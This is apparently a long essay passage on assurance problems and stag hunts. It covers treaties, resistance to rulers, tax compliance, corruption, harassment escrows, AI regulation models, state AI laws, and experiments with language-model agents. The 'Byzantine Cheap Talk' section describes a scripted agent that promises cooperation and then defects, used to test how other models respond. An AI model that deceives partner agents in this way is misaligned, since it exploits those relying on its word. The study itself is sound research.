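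The calculation assumes that the partner prefers joint cooperation. A partner who would rather exploit you may cooperate in the early steps and betray you later, as Kydd's aggressor does when the first gesture is too small. Equal steps limit what he can take, because you stop as soon as you see the betrayal. If the last step is much larger than the others, he has a reason to delay his betrayal until then.

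Some commitments can't be divided neatly into small steps, and some first steps can't be undone. If two states each have 1,000 missiles and destroy 100 at a time, a state that cheats gains a lead of only 100 before the other stops. That lead may matter little when the other state has 900 missiles left, but a great deal when it has none. Inspections also can't reveal what a future government will want, but Jervis thinks they still help because they relieve immediate fears and give some warning of later danger.

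### How these devices fail

Organisers must choose a threshold without knowing how many people will refuse. If each of the five households is 90 percent likely to sign, a contract that requires four signatures succeeds 92 percent of the time, while one that requires all five succeeds only 59 percent of the time. A high threshold also gives people a reason to refuse until someone offers them more. *Holdout* (Collins and Isaac, 2012) found that this behaviour reliably caused large losses in laboratory bargaining. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, which gives each of them a veto. Twenty-five years later, India, Pakistan and North Korea had not even signed it.

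A contract with too low a threshold is dangerous for its signers. If the well needs four contributions but the contract binds the signers when only three have signed, they each pay 3 and get no water. Tabarrok's mayor would make the same mistake by starting work with enough people for a five-foot dike when the flood will rise to six feet.

An assurance contract protects its signers only if the others pay. An organiser can ensure this by collecting the money in advance, but cannot do the same with a promise about future conduct. If signers can back out once the threshold is met, signing is little more than a non-binding statement of intent, and those who can enjoy the result without contributing have a reason to leave. States can usually leave a treaty. Canada, whose emissions were well above its target under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

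Dividing a commitment into steps helps only if each side can see whether the other has taken them. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, but the treaty did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The United States had already destroyed its own stocks, so for years it cooperated without knowing for sure that the Soviet Union was not doing the same. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

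## Trust in institutions and the oversight of power

Governments that sign a treaty have no court above them, whereas citizens of a country usually have courts, inspectors, auditors and police. These institutions also depend, however, on what people expect of one another. A court can order a ruler to return stolen land, but the order has no effect unless officials, soldiers and citizens act on it, and each of them may hesitate to act alone.

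### Two groups and one ruler

The political scientist Barry Weingast treated the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler can abuse one or both of two groups, and each group then decides whether to resist. Resisting involves some loss, and it succeeds only if both groups resist. The numbers that follow are illustrative and don't come from Weingast.

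Call the groups farmers and townspeople. Each has 8 a year if the ruler leaves it alone. The ruler can try to seize 3 from a group, and resisting costs a group 1. If both resist, the seizure fails and the ruler falls. Suppose the ruler tries to seize from both groups at once.

| Your group's choice | The other group resists | The other group submits |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | 7 | 4 |
| Submit | 5 | 5 |

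This is a stag hunt with a critical belief of one third. Each group needs only modest confidence that the other will join it in rising against the ruler, so a ruler who robs everybody takes a considerable risk.

He does better to rob only the farmers. The farmers' payoffs stay the same, but the townspeople now get 8 if they submit and 7 if they resist, whatever the farmers do, so they submit. The farmers foresee this and submit too. Dividing the groups works because one of them no longer faces a stag hunt.

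The townspeople have a reason to help only if they think ahead. Suppose each year is followed by another with probability d, and a ruler who gets away with robbing one group tosses a coin each year to choose the next victim. The townspeople then expect to lose 1.5 a year. Suppose also that joint resistance now would deter all later rulers from robbing either group. By resisting, the townspeople lose 1 this year but avoid an expected loss of 1.5 in every later year, so resistance is worthwhile if 1.5d/(1 − d) is above 1, or d is above 0.4.

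That holds only if the farmers resist too. When d is 0.5, the townspeople gain 0.5 by resisting alongside the farmers and lose 1 by resisting alone, so they need to believe the farmers are at least two-thirds likely to resist. When d is 0.9, the gain rises to 12.5 and the loss is still 1, so a likelihood of about 7 percent is enough. Looking ahead gives the townspeople a reason to defend the farmers' rights, but they still need assurance that the farmers will resist, just as Hobbes's Foole still needed assurance when the game was repeated.

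A ruler can still prevent the groups from uniting against him. If he always robs the farmers, the townspeople have nothing to fear. If he also gives the townspeople 1 of the 3 he takes, they have 9 a year, more than they would have under a ruler who respected everyone's rights. No promise from the farmers will then persuade them to oppose him. Weingast thought citizens would find it hard to resolve such asymmetries between groups without some central direction.

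The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui studied this situation in the laboratory, with one participant as the leader and two as subordinates who had to challenge the leader together. In *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2014), they found that repeating the game was far from enough to deter leaders, and that communication between the subordinates was critical. In another experiment, *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015), the leader took money from a victim and shared it with a beneficiary. Successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent when the participants could write freely to each other instead of sending restricted messages. Some beneficiaries evidently sided with the victim even though the leader had paid them not to. But in a related experiment, leaders who could read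 the subordinates' messages used them to decide whom to target.

### A rule that everyone can see broken

Groups that are ready to defend each other may still disagree about what counts as an abuse. If the ruler takes the farmers' grain and calls it an emergency tax, the farmers may consider it robbery while the townspeople consider it ordinary government. Even if both groups consider it robbery, neither knows that the other does.

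A public rule, such as "no tax without a vote of the assembly", replaces this judgement with a fact. Everyone can see whether the assembly voted, and knows that the others can see it too. The rule can work without being the best possible one. A limit of either a tenth or an eighth of the harvest would do, provided that both groups use the same limit. A ruler who expects joint resistance as soon as he crosses the limit does better to stay within it. Weingast called such an arrangement self-enforcing, because officials respect the limits out of their own interest.

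English politics in the 1680s followed this pattern. The Whigs and Tories had long been enemies, and James II at first ruled with Tory support. After he turned on the Tories as well, leading members of both parties invited William of Orange to invade in 1688. The Bill of Rights that followed listed things a monarch could not do, including raising money without Parliament's consent. Any later monarch who did one of these things would have given both parties the same signal to resist.

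Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, built a general account of legal order on this idea. They argue that law depends less on a powerful central enforcer than on a shared public way of classifying conduct as acceptable or wrong, which lets ordinary people coordinate to punish wrongdoers.

A ruler may welcome a council that can judge him. If his supporters never meet, he can cheat them one at a time, so they have little reason to believe his promises. A council lets them compare how he treats them, which makes his promises more credible and his support easier to recruit. A clear rule about what a ruler may not do draws attention away from whatever it omits. If the Bill of Rights lists ten forbidden acts and the ruler tries one that isn't listed, each group has less reason to expect the other to object than it had before the list existed.

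### Paying taxes when others pay

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi described most tax payment as quasi-voluntary. People choose to pay, but the state punishes those it catches not paying. Levi argued that people comply willingly when they expect the government to keep its side of the bargain and other taxpayers to pay their share. The economist C. Ford Runge had argued more broadly in *Institutions and the Free Rider* (1984) that economists were too quick to see prisoner's dilemmas in public life. In his view, where people are willing to contribute if others do, institutions serve mainly to help them predict what others will do.

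Suppose that a fifth of taxpayers always pay, a fifth pay only if forced, and the other three fifths pay if they expect at least half of the population to do so. Then 20 percent pay when people expect widespread evasion, and 80 percent pay when they expect most others to pay. To move from 20 percent to 80, the government has to force at least another 30 percent of the population to pay. Once 80 percent pay, it needs to watch only the 20 percent who would never pay willingly, mostly to reassure the rest. The same number of inspectors could therefore look ample in a country where most people already pay and useless in one where most evade.

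This assumes that most people want to do their share. A taxpayer who cares only about money faces a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance that others will pay gives them no reason to pay.

Experiments with letters from tax authorities give mixed evidence about how common the two kinds of taxpayer are. *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) found that telling people in Minnesota that most taxpayers were honest had little or no effect on what they reported. *The Behavioralist as Tax Collector* (Hallsworth and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Britain who were late with their tax paid sooner after reading that nine out of ten people pay on time. But the British taxpayers had already declared what they owed, so the letters affected how promptly they paid rather than how honestly they reported. A conditional taxpayer might also reasonably ignore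 a sentence in a letter, because it is weak evidence of what their neighbours do.

### Why anti-corruption reforms fail

Reformers have usually treated corruption as a principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a minister or the voters, hands a task to an agent, such as a customs officer, who abuses it when the principal isn't looking. Reformers have therefore favored closer monitoring and heavier punishment. Persson, Rothstein and Teorell, in *Why Anticorruption Reform Fails* (2013), argue that this remedy fails in thoroughly corrupt countries because it assumes that someone honest is in charge of the monitoring. They conclude from interviews in Kenya and Uganda that corruption there is a collective action problem. People could condemn bribery and still see no point in being the only one to refuse.

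An illustration shows how monitoring can fail. Suppose an official's payoffs depend on what most colleagues do:

| Your choice | Most colleagues are honest | Most colleagues take bribes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse bribes | 5 | 1 |
| Take bribes | 4 | 3 |

An official who refuses bribes in a corrupt office loses income and makes enemies. The office is in a stag hunt, and refusing bribes is the better choice only for an official who is at least two-thirds sure that most of the others are honest. Suppose the government introduces a penalty of 1.5 for taking bribes and relies on colleagues and supervisors to report offenders. In an honest office they report them, so taking bribes yields only 2.5, and the confidence an official needs falls to 44 percent. This helps the office stay honest. In a corrupt office nobody reports anybody, so taking bribes still yields 3 and the penalty has no effect.

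A reform that replaces many officials at once is more likely to succeed, because each newcomer can expect honest colleagues. Georgia did this in the mid-2000s when it dismissed its entire traffic police and recruited a new force. But it also paid the recruits far better, which would have made bribes less tempting even without any change in expectations.

Several critics object that the collective action account leaves out what people gain from corruption. Peiffer (2015), in *Corruption and collective action*, argues that corruption persists partly because it solves social, political and economic problems for those who engage in it. A family that pays a nurse to be seen today may have no other way to get care. Making everyone honest would not help that family unless the clinic also had enough nurses. Peiffer thinks reformers need to consider this function of corruption together with weak monitoring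 and the belief that everyone is corrupt.

Bauhr and Nasiritousi (2011) distinguish between "need" corruption, in which people pay for services they are entitled to, and "greed" corruption, in which they pay for advantages they are not entitled to. People who must bribe a clerk for a birth certificate know they are losing, and might resist if others did. But when a contractor and a minister split the profits of an inflated contract, the cost is spread over millions of taxpayers who may never hear of it. Few people then have a reason to act, however much they trust one another.

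The contractor and the minister are not in a stag hunt either. They prefer a corrupt system with themselves at the top to an honest one, so for them R is below P. In a reply to their critics, Persson and colleagues accept that corruption can solve individuals' problems in the short term, but maintain that it remains a collective problem. They add that elites will be the least likely to carry out reform, which is hard to reconcile with a stag hunt that includes everybody. The model fits better if it covers only the clerks, citizens and junior officials who would gain from honest government, and the elite take the role of Weingast's ruler.

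Interviews can't settle how many officials are honest but frustrated, because both they and contented dishonest officials would say that "everyone does it."

### Complaints held in escrow

People who want to report a powerful person face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes the "claimant's dilemma" of people sexually harassed by the same person. A lone accuser risks retaliation and disbelief, while several accusers support one another's accounts, so each may be willing to complain if others do but unwilling to go first. They are worse off than the hunters in one respect, because they may not know who the other victims are or whether there are any.

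Ayres and Unkovic propose an allegation escrow. A victim gives her complaint to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it secret until someone else names the same person and then forwards both complaints. This works much like an assurance contract, since a complaint that nobody joins is never forwarded. Escrow also makes the complaints more credible, because two people who separately submit similar accounts could not have known of each other's unless they colluded, whereas someone who accuses a professor after reading about an earlier accusation might be copying it.

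The danger is that people who would have complained openly will use the escrow instead, and that nobody will match their complaint. Ayres and Unkovic simulated both effects at a university. They assumed that a tenth of victims would complain directly if there were no escrow, and that 5 percent of these victims and 15 percent of those who would have kept silent would use an escrow if there were one. If a professor has harassed two students, each then has a 9.5 percent chance of complaining directly and a 14 percent chance of using the escrow. An investigation begins if either complains directly (an 18.1 percent chance) or if both use the escrow (another 2 percent).

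| Students harassed by the same professor | Chance of an investigation without an escrow | Chance with an escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 19% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% |

The escrow helps against repeat offenders but slightly protects offenders with only one victim. Across the whole simulation, about three quarters of the complaints in escrow go unmatched. If the intermediary waits for three complaints instead of two, 97 percent go unmatched. If 70 percent of victims would have complained directly without the escrow, it reduces the number of investigations. The inputs came from informally asking professors and students what they expected, so the simulation shows when an escrow could help, but not by how much.

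Callisto, a non-profit organisation, has run such an escrow at American colleges since 2015. According to its *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, 10 percent of the records placed in the escrow since its launch had been matched, and 15 percent of those placed that year. Both rates are below the simulation's rate of about a quarter, though some records may have been matched later. The rates may be lower partly because each college matched only its own records. The New York Health Foundation, which funded a pilot, reports that some administrators saw limited use in matching because they were concerned about perpetrators from outside their college.

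Callisto also found that survivors of sexual assault who visited its website were six times as likely to report the assault to their college or the police as those who did not. The website may not have caused the difference, because people already thinking of reporting are more likely to look for a way to do it.

A randomised trial could separate the two explanations. Boudreau, Chassang and González-Torres (2025) worked with a telephone helpline for garment workers in Bangladesh and gave some factories an escrow and others only the ordinary helpline. They trained workers in 167 factories, which raised calls about less urgent problems by 44 percent but did not increase calls about urgent ones, which include physical and sexual harassment. These figures measure the effect of hearing about the helpline, not the effect of the escrow. A later summary of the project, *Whistleblowing and Worker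 Wellbeing*, describes the study as complete but does not report whether the escrow had an effect.

The evidence that fear keeps victims silent is stronger. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by phone and automatically recorded a random share of the answers as complaints, so a manager who saw a complaint against him could not be sure that the worker had made it. Reports of sexual harassment rose from 1.8 percent of workers to about 6.7 percent, and reports of physical harassment from 1.5 to about 5.9 percent. The method made each worker safer whatever the others answered, so workers did not need assurance about one another. Some of the silence that looks like a stag hunt may therefore come simply from fear of being identified.

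An escrow also moves the problem of trust to whoever holds the complaints. A victim who suspects that the intermediary will warn the accused will not use the escrow. Cryptographers have designed escrows in which several organisations share control, and a complaint can be opened early only if a majority of them act together.

### Models of AI regulation

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and co-authors have used evolutionary game theory to study trust in artificial intelligence. In their model, developers decide whether to make a safe product, regulators whether to enforce the rules, and users whether to adopt the product. According to *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), this work found that regulation was effective and development was safe only if users made their trust in developers depend on how effective the regulators were.

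The payoffs in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) show why. A safe product is worth 4 to the user. Selling any product is worth 4 to the developer, but safety costs 0.5, and a strict regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. The regulator gets 4 when users adopt the product, for example through taxes on sales. Being strict costs it 0.5, punishing a developer costs another 0.5, and the government pays it a reward, b, for catching an unsafe developer. In one version, the user loses 0.4 from an unsafe product. The table lists the payoffs to user, developer and regulator in that order.

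| Developer and regulator | Users adopt any product | Users adopt only if the regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, strict | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Safe, lenient | 4, 3.5, 4 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| Unsafe, strict | −0.4, 2.5, 3 + b | −0.4, 2.5, 3 + b |
| Unsafe, lenient | −0.4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

If users will adopt any product, a regulator facing a safe developer saves 0.5 by becoming lenient. The developer then gains 0.5 by cutting corners, and users lose by adopting. When b is below 1, the regulator has no reason to become strict again, so users are best off if they stop using AI.

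If users adopt AI only under a strict regulator, a lenient one loses all its revenue. The regulator then does best by being strict, developers by making their AI safe, and users by adopting it. But if users refuse AI altogether, developers have no reason to pay for safety and regulators have no reason to pay for enforcement, so the game has a second equilibrium, as in an assurance game. The equilibrium without adoption is less secure than the bad equilibrium in a stag hunt, because users lose nothing by announcing that they would trust a strict regulator, and a regulator who believes them gains by becoming strict.

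All this depends on the cost of oversight. Buscemi and colleagues also consider a regulator for whom strictness costs 5. Being strict would then give the regulator a payoff of −1 even when users respond and developers comply, so trust could not lead to a good equilibrium. The harm to users is also mild in these models. A user who loses 0.4 from an unsafe product and gains 4 from a safe one should adopt a product if it has more than a 9 percent chance of being safe. If the loss were 8, the chance would have to be above two thirds.

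Buscemi and colleagues had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the three roles. Newer models have since overtaken both. In one-round games, the GPT-4o agents mostly refused to adopt AI when users could not see the regulator's reputation, and became more trusting and compliant when they could. The Mistral agents did the reverse, mostly settling on no adoption, unsafe development and lenient regulation when users could see the regulator's reputation. Over ten rounds, the GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while cooperation among the Mistral agents fell at first and then recovered.

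The two models behaved very differently with identical payoffs, so the results are better evidence about the models than about regulation. They still give any government considering letting a language model draft or enforce its rules reason for caution, because the choice of model could decide the outcome.

Two related papers change who checks AI developers. *Media and responsible AI governance* adds journalists and other commentators, who can act as informal regulators by investigating developers. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer repeatedly and choose how often to check its system's output. The regulator is only part of the background in this model, but weak enforcement still lets unsafe development persist or even become dominant.

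### What the state AI laws reveal

In these models, users who trust conditionally can see whether the regulator is strict. Real users seldom can, and AI developers can't easily see one another's safety work either. Three American states have passed laws that give outsiders some of this information.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks, and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from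 2028, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes as a first among the states.

These requirements differ in how much assurance they give:

- **Published frameworks** show rivals and the public what each developer says it will do. They are more than cheap talk, because California forbids materially false statements about whether a developer is following its framework. But developers largely write their own standards, so one that promises little can comply fully.
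- **Incident reports** tell the state when something has gone wrong. Rivals and the public learn much less, since California exempts the reports from its public records law and provides only for anonymised summaries.
- **Whistleblower protection** reduces what an employee loses by reporting alone, and so makes it less important whether colleagues will do the same.
- **Audits** come closest to verification, because someone other than the developer does the checking. They can reassure a rival only if the rival learns the result and believes the auditor.

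The laws probably have more effect through the information they provide than through their penalties. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. That fine does little to deter a developer that would save more than $1 million by neglecting safety. A credible audit of rivals could have more effect on a developer that would rather be careful but fears that those rivals are not. A later section considers whether such information could support an agreement to slow AI development.

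### Confidence in the wrong overseer

Audits and evaluations give no assurance to people who distrust the evaluator. In September 2026, after four leading American AI companies had endorsed a possible pause in development, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reported that few people trusted the companies or the safety experts close to them. Anthropic had suggested METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, as an independent evaluator. Sceptics pointed to financial and personal ties between the two. They also objected more generally that safety organisations employ former staff of the AI companies and accept free use of their models.

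Some of the critics also doubted the companies' motives. White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. The companies may still be sincere. Gavin Baker, another investor, accepted that Anthropic's chief executive was sincere but noted that the proposed rules would be good for the company's business. But a rival can't observe sincerity, and a proposal that benefits its author is weak evidence of sincerity, for the same reason that Aumann distrusted a hunter's promise.

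Oversight needs trustworthy overseers as well as trust in them. Trust is a belief about an overseer, while trustworthiness depends on what the overseer does. Suppose that 70 of 100 AI products are safe and 30 are unsafe, and that a user gains 1 from each safe product and loses 9 from each unsafe one. A careful auditor passes all the safe products and 3 of the unsafe ones, while a careless auditor passes everything. A user who trusts the auditor and uses every product that passes gains a total of 43 with the careful auditor and loses 200 with the careless one.

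| The auditor | The user adopts whatever the auditor passes | The user ignores the auditor and adopts nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 43 | 0 |
| Careless | −200 | 0 |

A campaign that persuaded users to trust the auditor would help them in the top row and harm them far more in the bottom row. It would also give the auditor less reason to be careful. Similarly, in Buscemi and colleagues' model, users who adopt any product give the regulator a reason to be lenient. Deposit insurance has a comparable effect, since insured depositors have little reason to watch their bank.

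Users need some way to tell the two auditors apart. If they knew roughly how many products were unsafe, they could compare how many each auditor passes, which in this example is 73 for the careful auditor and 100 for the careless one. An auditor could also let outsiders submit systems with known faults and publish how many it caught. Olson reports that several people with ties to Washington are considering starting their own evaluators. More evaluators would make such comparisons easier, but a developer free to choose its evaluator would have a reason to pick the most lenient one.

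## AI agents in stag hunts

Companies increasingly let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, work alongside agents that other companies run. Some of their joint tasks are stag hunts. Suppose four agents manage the stock of four firms in a supply chain, and all four firms would save money on a shared ordering system that works only if every firm switches to it. A firm that switches while another holds back loses its orders, whereas a firm that stays on the old system keeps them whatever the others do. To switch, each agent needs some reason to expect that the other three will too.

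### Learning from failed hunts

Early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to repeat the more rewarding actions more often. Suppose two such programs play the stag hunt in which a shared stag is worth 4 to each, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt 0. At first they choose at random, so hunting stag brings each of them 2 on average and hunting hare brings 3. Both start to hunt hare more often. By the time each hunts stag only 40 percent of the time, stag brings 1.6 on average, while hare still brings 3. Once each hunts stag in only one round out of twenty, they hunt it together in about one round out of 400 and have almost no chance to learn that doing so brings more than hunting hare.

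Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, proposed changing what one of the programs counts as a reward. Suppose an agent gives weight a to its partner's payoff and weight 1 − a to its own. A shared stag is still worth 4 to it, and hunting hare together is still worth 3. Hunting stag alone is now worth 3a, because the partner gets a hare. Hunting hare while the partner hunts stag is worth 3(1 − a). The critical belief becomes

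p* = (3 − 3a) / (4 − 3(1 − a) + 3 − 3a) = 3(1 − a)/4

Stag is risk-dominant when *a* is above one third. With equal weights, the critical belief is three eighths, as it was for the hunters who valued each other's payoffs as much as their own.

Changing one agent can change what both do. Suppose two agents have each observed ten earlier partners, seven of whom hunted stag, and each uses that share to estimate the chance that its partner will hunt stag. If both are selfish, they hunt hare, because a selfish agent hunts stag only when its estimate is above three quarters. Each then sees the other hunt hare, which lowers both estimates. But if one agent gives its partner's payoff the same weight as its own, it hunts stag at 70 percent. After three rounds, its selfish partner has seen stag in 10 of 13 cases, or 77 percent, and starts hunting stag too. The agent that hunted stag alone lost 9 points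 in those rounds compared with hunting hare, and it recovers them after the two have hunted stag together nine times. If only five of the ten earlier partners had hunted stag, that agent would give up after four rounds, long before its partner's estimate reached three quarters.

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of learners in a hunt where a shared stag was worth 2 and the safe option 1, and varied the loss from hunting alone. Making one learner prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, although neither guaranteed success. The method also helped in more complex games, including an Atari game that the agents learned from screen pixels. In five-player games, one prosocial agent could make a large difference if the others played only with it. When everyone played with everyone, or when the lowest effort determined the result, even several prosocial agents sometimes made no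 difference.

In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang and colleagues (2021) kept the agents selfish but trained them in many versions of the game with randomly altered rewards. They then picked the agents that did best in the original game and trained them further there. If a hare is worth 1 in one version, agents that choose at random earn more on average from stag and learn to hunt it. Back in the original game, each gets 4 by continuing to hunt stag and only 3 by switching to hare. The developer must train all the agents together, whereas Peysakhovich and Lerer's method requires control of just one.

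Most recent experiments use language models, which read the rules of a game as text and reply with a choice. These agents start with tendencies from their training, so they don't need thousands of failed hunts to learn caution. They can also communicate in ordinary language.

### One word before the hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four language models play a stag hunt for three rounds. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. A model that hunted hare always got 3, and one that hunted stag got nothing if any other hunted hare. Stag is the better choice if there is more than a 30 percent chance that all three others will hunt it, or about a 67 percent chance for each one.

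The game was played by one agent each from Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, all since overtaken by newer models. When the agents could not communicate, the cooperation rate was zero. When each could first broadcast a single nonbinding word, it was 96.7 percent. The agents quickly settled on "stag", which made up 73 percent of the messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well. Aumann's doubt about promises does not apply here, because a hare hunter in this game gets 3 whatever the others do, so no agent had a reason to mislead the rest.

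Groups made up of two pairs, each pair from one model family, cooperated 52.2 percent of the time when the agents could not exchange messages and every time when they could. Models from the same family may tend to make the same choice. If the two members of each pair always did so, and each agent could count on that, an agent would need to be only 30 percent sure that the other pair would cooperate for cooperating to be its better choice.

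Talk helped less when the payoffs rewarded defection. Madmoun and Lahlou also had the four models play a game in which each put tokens into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally. Players could then spend tokens to punish one another. With a multiplier of 1.6, a player got back only 0.4 of each token it gave, so giving was a losing choice, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but lowered average payoffs from 184 to 128 tokens, because other agents exploited and punished those that signalled cooperation. With a multiplier of 4, a player got back the whole of each token it gave. Messages then raised contributions from 55 to 100 percent and average payoffs from 458 to 480 tokens.

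Madmoun and Lahlou repeated this second version with three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview. Cooperation rose from zero to 100 percent, which they take as confirmation of their results. But this version is an easier test than the stag hunt, because an agent that contributes alone loses nothing unless someone punishes it.

### When one agent breaks its word

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used the same payoffs and one-word messages in five-round games, with 20 games per condition. When the same four models played together, all four hunted stag in 77 percent of rounds. The study then replaced one model with a simple program that always announced "stag" but hunted hare. Catching a stag required all four players, so no group with the program could succeed, and the experiment measured how the other three players responded.

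In the first round, 98 percent of the agents hunted stag. After the broken promise, 43 percent hunted it in the second round and 38 percent in the last, although each attempt gave up the 3 points a hare would have earned. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good and averaged 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama usually did not and averaged 0.45. In one game, Qwen chose stag again after four failures on the grounds that the "repeated use of cooperative words might indicate a growing trust".

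These tendencies were stable for some models but not others. In groups of four, GPT-4o always gave up on stag after a broken promise, and in some games it hunted hare in the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. In groups of five and six, it gave up for good in fewer than half of the games. An operator who tests an agent in a group of one size may therefore learn little about how it will behave in a group of another size.

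A member who breaks its word only half the time presents a harder problem. If the other three kept hunting stag, they would catch one in every second round and average 5 points, more than the 3 from hare. Hunting stag is worthwhile for one of them only if it is at least 60 percent sure that its two reliable partners will both do the same, or about 77 percent sure of each. In El Mir and colleagues' experiment, the three hunted stag 61 percent of the time, and the whole group succeeded in only 12 percent of rounds. The three averaged 2.37 points, less than they would have earned if they had all kept hunting stag or all hunted hare.

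### When reports and actions go wrong

An agent can also let its partners down because other software changes what it does. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. All the agents in a group were copies of the same model. In the main version, a stag hunt succeeded if at least three of the five agents joined it. Each stag hunter then got 4, or nothing if the hunt failed, while hunting hare always yielded 2. Because the hunt could succeed without two of the agents, an agent needed to be only about 39 percent sure that each of the others would join for hunting stag to be worthwhile.

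Games lasted up to four rounds. The agents chose in turn, and each saw the reported choices of those before it. In every game, a program reversed the choices of one to four agents, both in the public reports and in the hunt itself, and nobody told the agents about the reversals.

The group succeeded in 97 percent of rounds when the program reversed one agent's choices, but in only 12 percent when it reversed four agents' choices. In 78 percent of the rounds with four reversals, at least three of the five agents had originally chosen stag. Most of the drop therefore came directly from the reversals. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses four of them, only one still hunts it. An operator who saw only the failed hunts might retrain the agents, even though the software that carried out their decisions was at fault.

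The agents whose choices the program left alone became more cautious, but probably not cautious enough. They averaged 1.7 points when the program reversed the choices of three other agents and 1.4 when it reversed four, although choosing hare would have guaranteed them 2. Liu and colleagues estimate that an agent that had seen only stag reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one that had seen only hare reports. Because the program changed reports and actions together, the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from false information and how much from the reversed actions.

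### Ten agents who must all agree

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) gave agents a much harder task. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played for 20 rounds without exchanging messages. Catching a stag required all ten agents and was worth 20 to each, a hare was worth 12, and a failed stag hunt was worth nothing. For stag to be the better choice, an agent had to be more than 60 percent sure that all nine others would hunt it, which means about 94 percent sure of each. Groups of people who needed similar confidence in one another usually ended up making the lowest effort.

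The ten agents did better. Ilami and Heydari added up each group's points, counting each round 5 percent less than the one before. On this scale, a group that always hunted stag would score about 2,566 and a group that always hunted hare about 1,540. When agents learned only whether the last hunt had succeeded and how many had hunted hare, groups averaged 2,082. When they also saw every other agent's past choices, groups averaged 2,408. With only twelve groups in each condition, Ilami and Heydari found no significant relationship between the amount of information and the score.

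Partial success could also be worse than none. In one condition, agents got most of their information about particular members only late in the game, and groups scored an average of 1,247. A group can score less than 1,540 only if some members keep hunting stag and failing.

### Why payoffs do not explain the differences

The table compares these experiments by how sure an agent had to be of each of the others, if their choices were independent.

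| Experiment | Stag hunters needed | Confidence needed in each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madmoun and Lahlou: four different models, silent | 4 of 4 | 67% | No cooperation |
| Madmoun and Lahlou: two pairs of related models, silent | 4 of 4 | 67% | 52% cooperation |
| Madmoun and Lahlou: four different models, one word each | 4 of 4 | 67% | 97% cooperation |
| El Mir and colleagues: four different models, one word each | 4 of 4 | 67% | All hunted stag in 77% of rounds |
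| Liu and colleagues: five copies, one reversed | 3 of 5 | 39% | Success in 97% of rounds |
| Ilami and Heydari: ten copies, silent | 10 of 10 | 94% | About 53% to 85% of the possible gain over hare |

The ten agents did far better at cooperating than the four different models that played without communicating, even though the payoffs alone would predict that the ten would cooperate least. One likely reason is that copies of a model tend to choose alike, so they are much more likely to all hunt stag than if they chose independently.

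The researchers also gave their agents different instructions. Madmoun and Lahlou told each agent that its sole objective was to maximise its personal score, and described stag as the best collective outcome and hare as "the safe, low-risk outcome". Ilami and Heydari told theirs that when the group coordinates on stag, "everyone earns far more than by hunting Hare". Liu and colleagues told each agent to "help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium". This is close to asking it to use team reasoning, so an agent that then hunts stag may just be following its instructions.

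El Mir and colleagues found that even small changes in wording affected cooperation. In one condition, they placed the four agents in a ring and told each one that it could see only its neighbours' messages. All four hunted stag in 5 percent of rounds. When the program hid the same messages without telling the agents, all four hunted stag in every round. The researchers conjecture that agents who know about hidden messages worry about the players who sent them.

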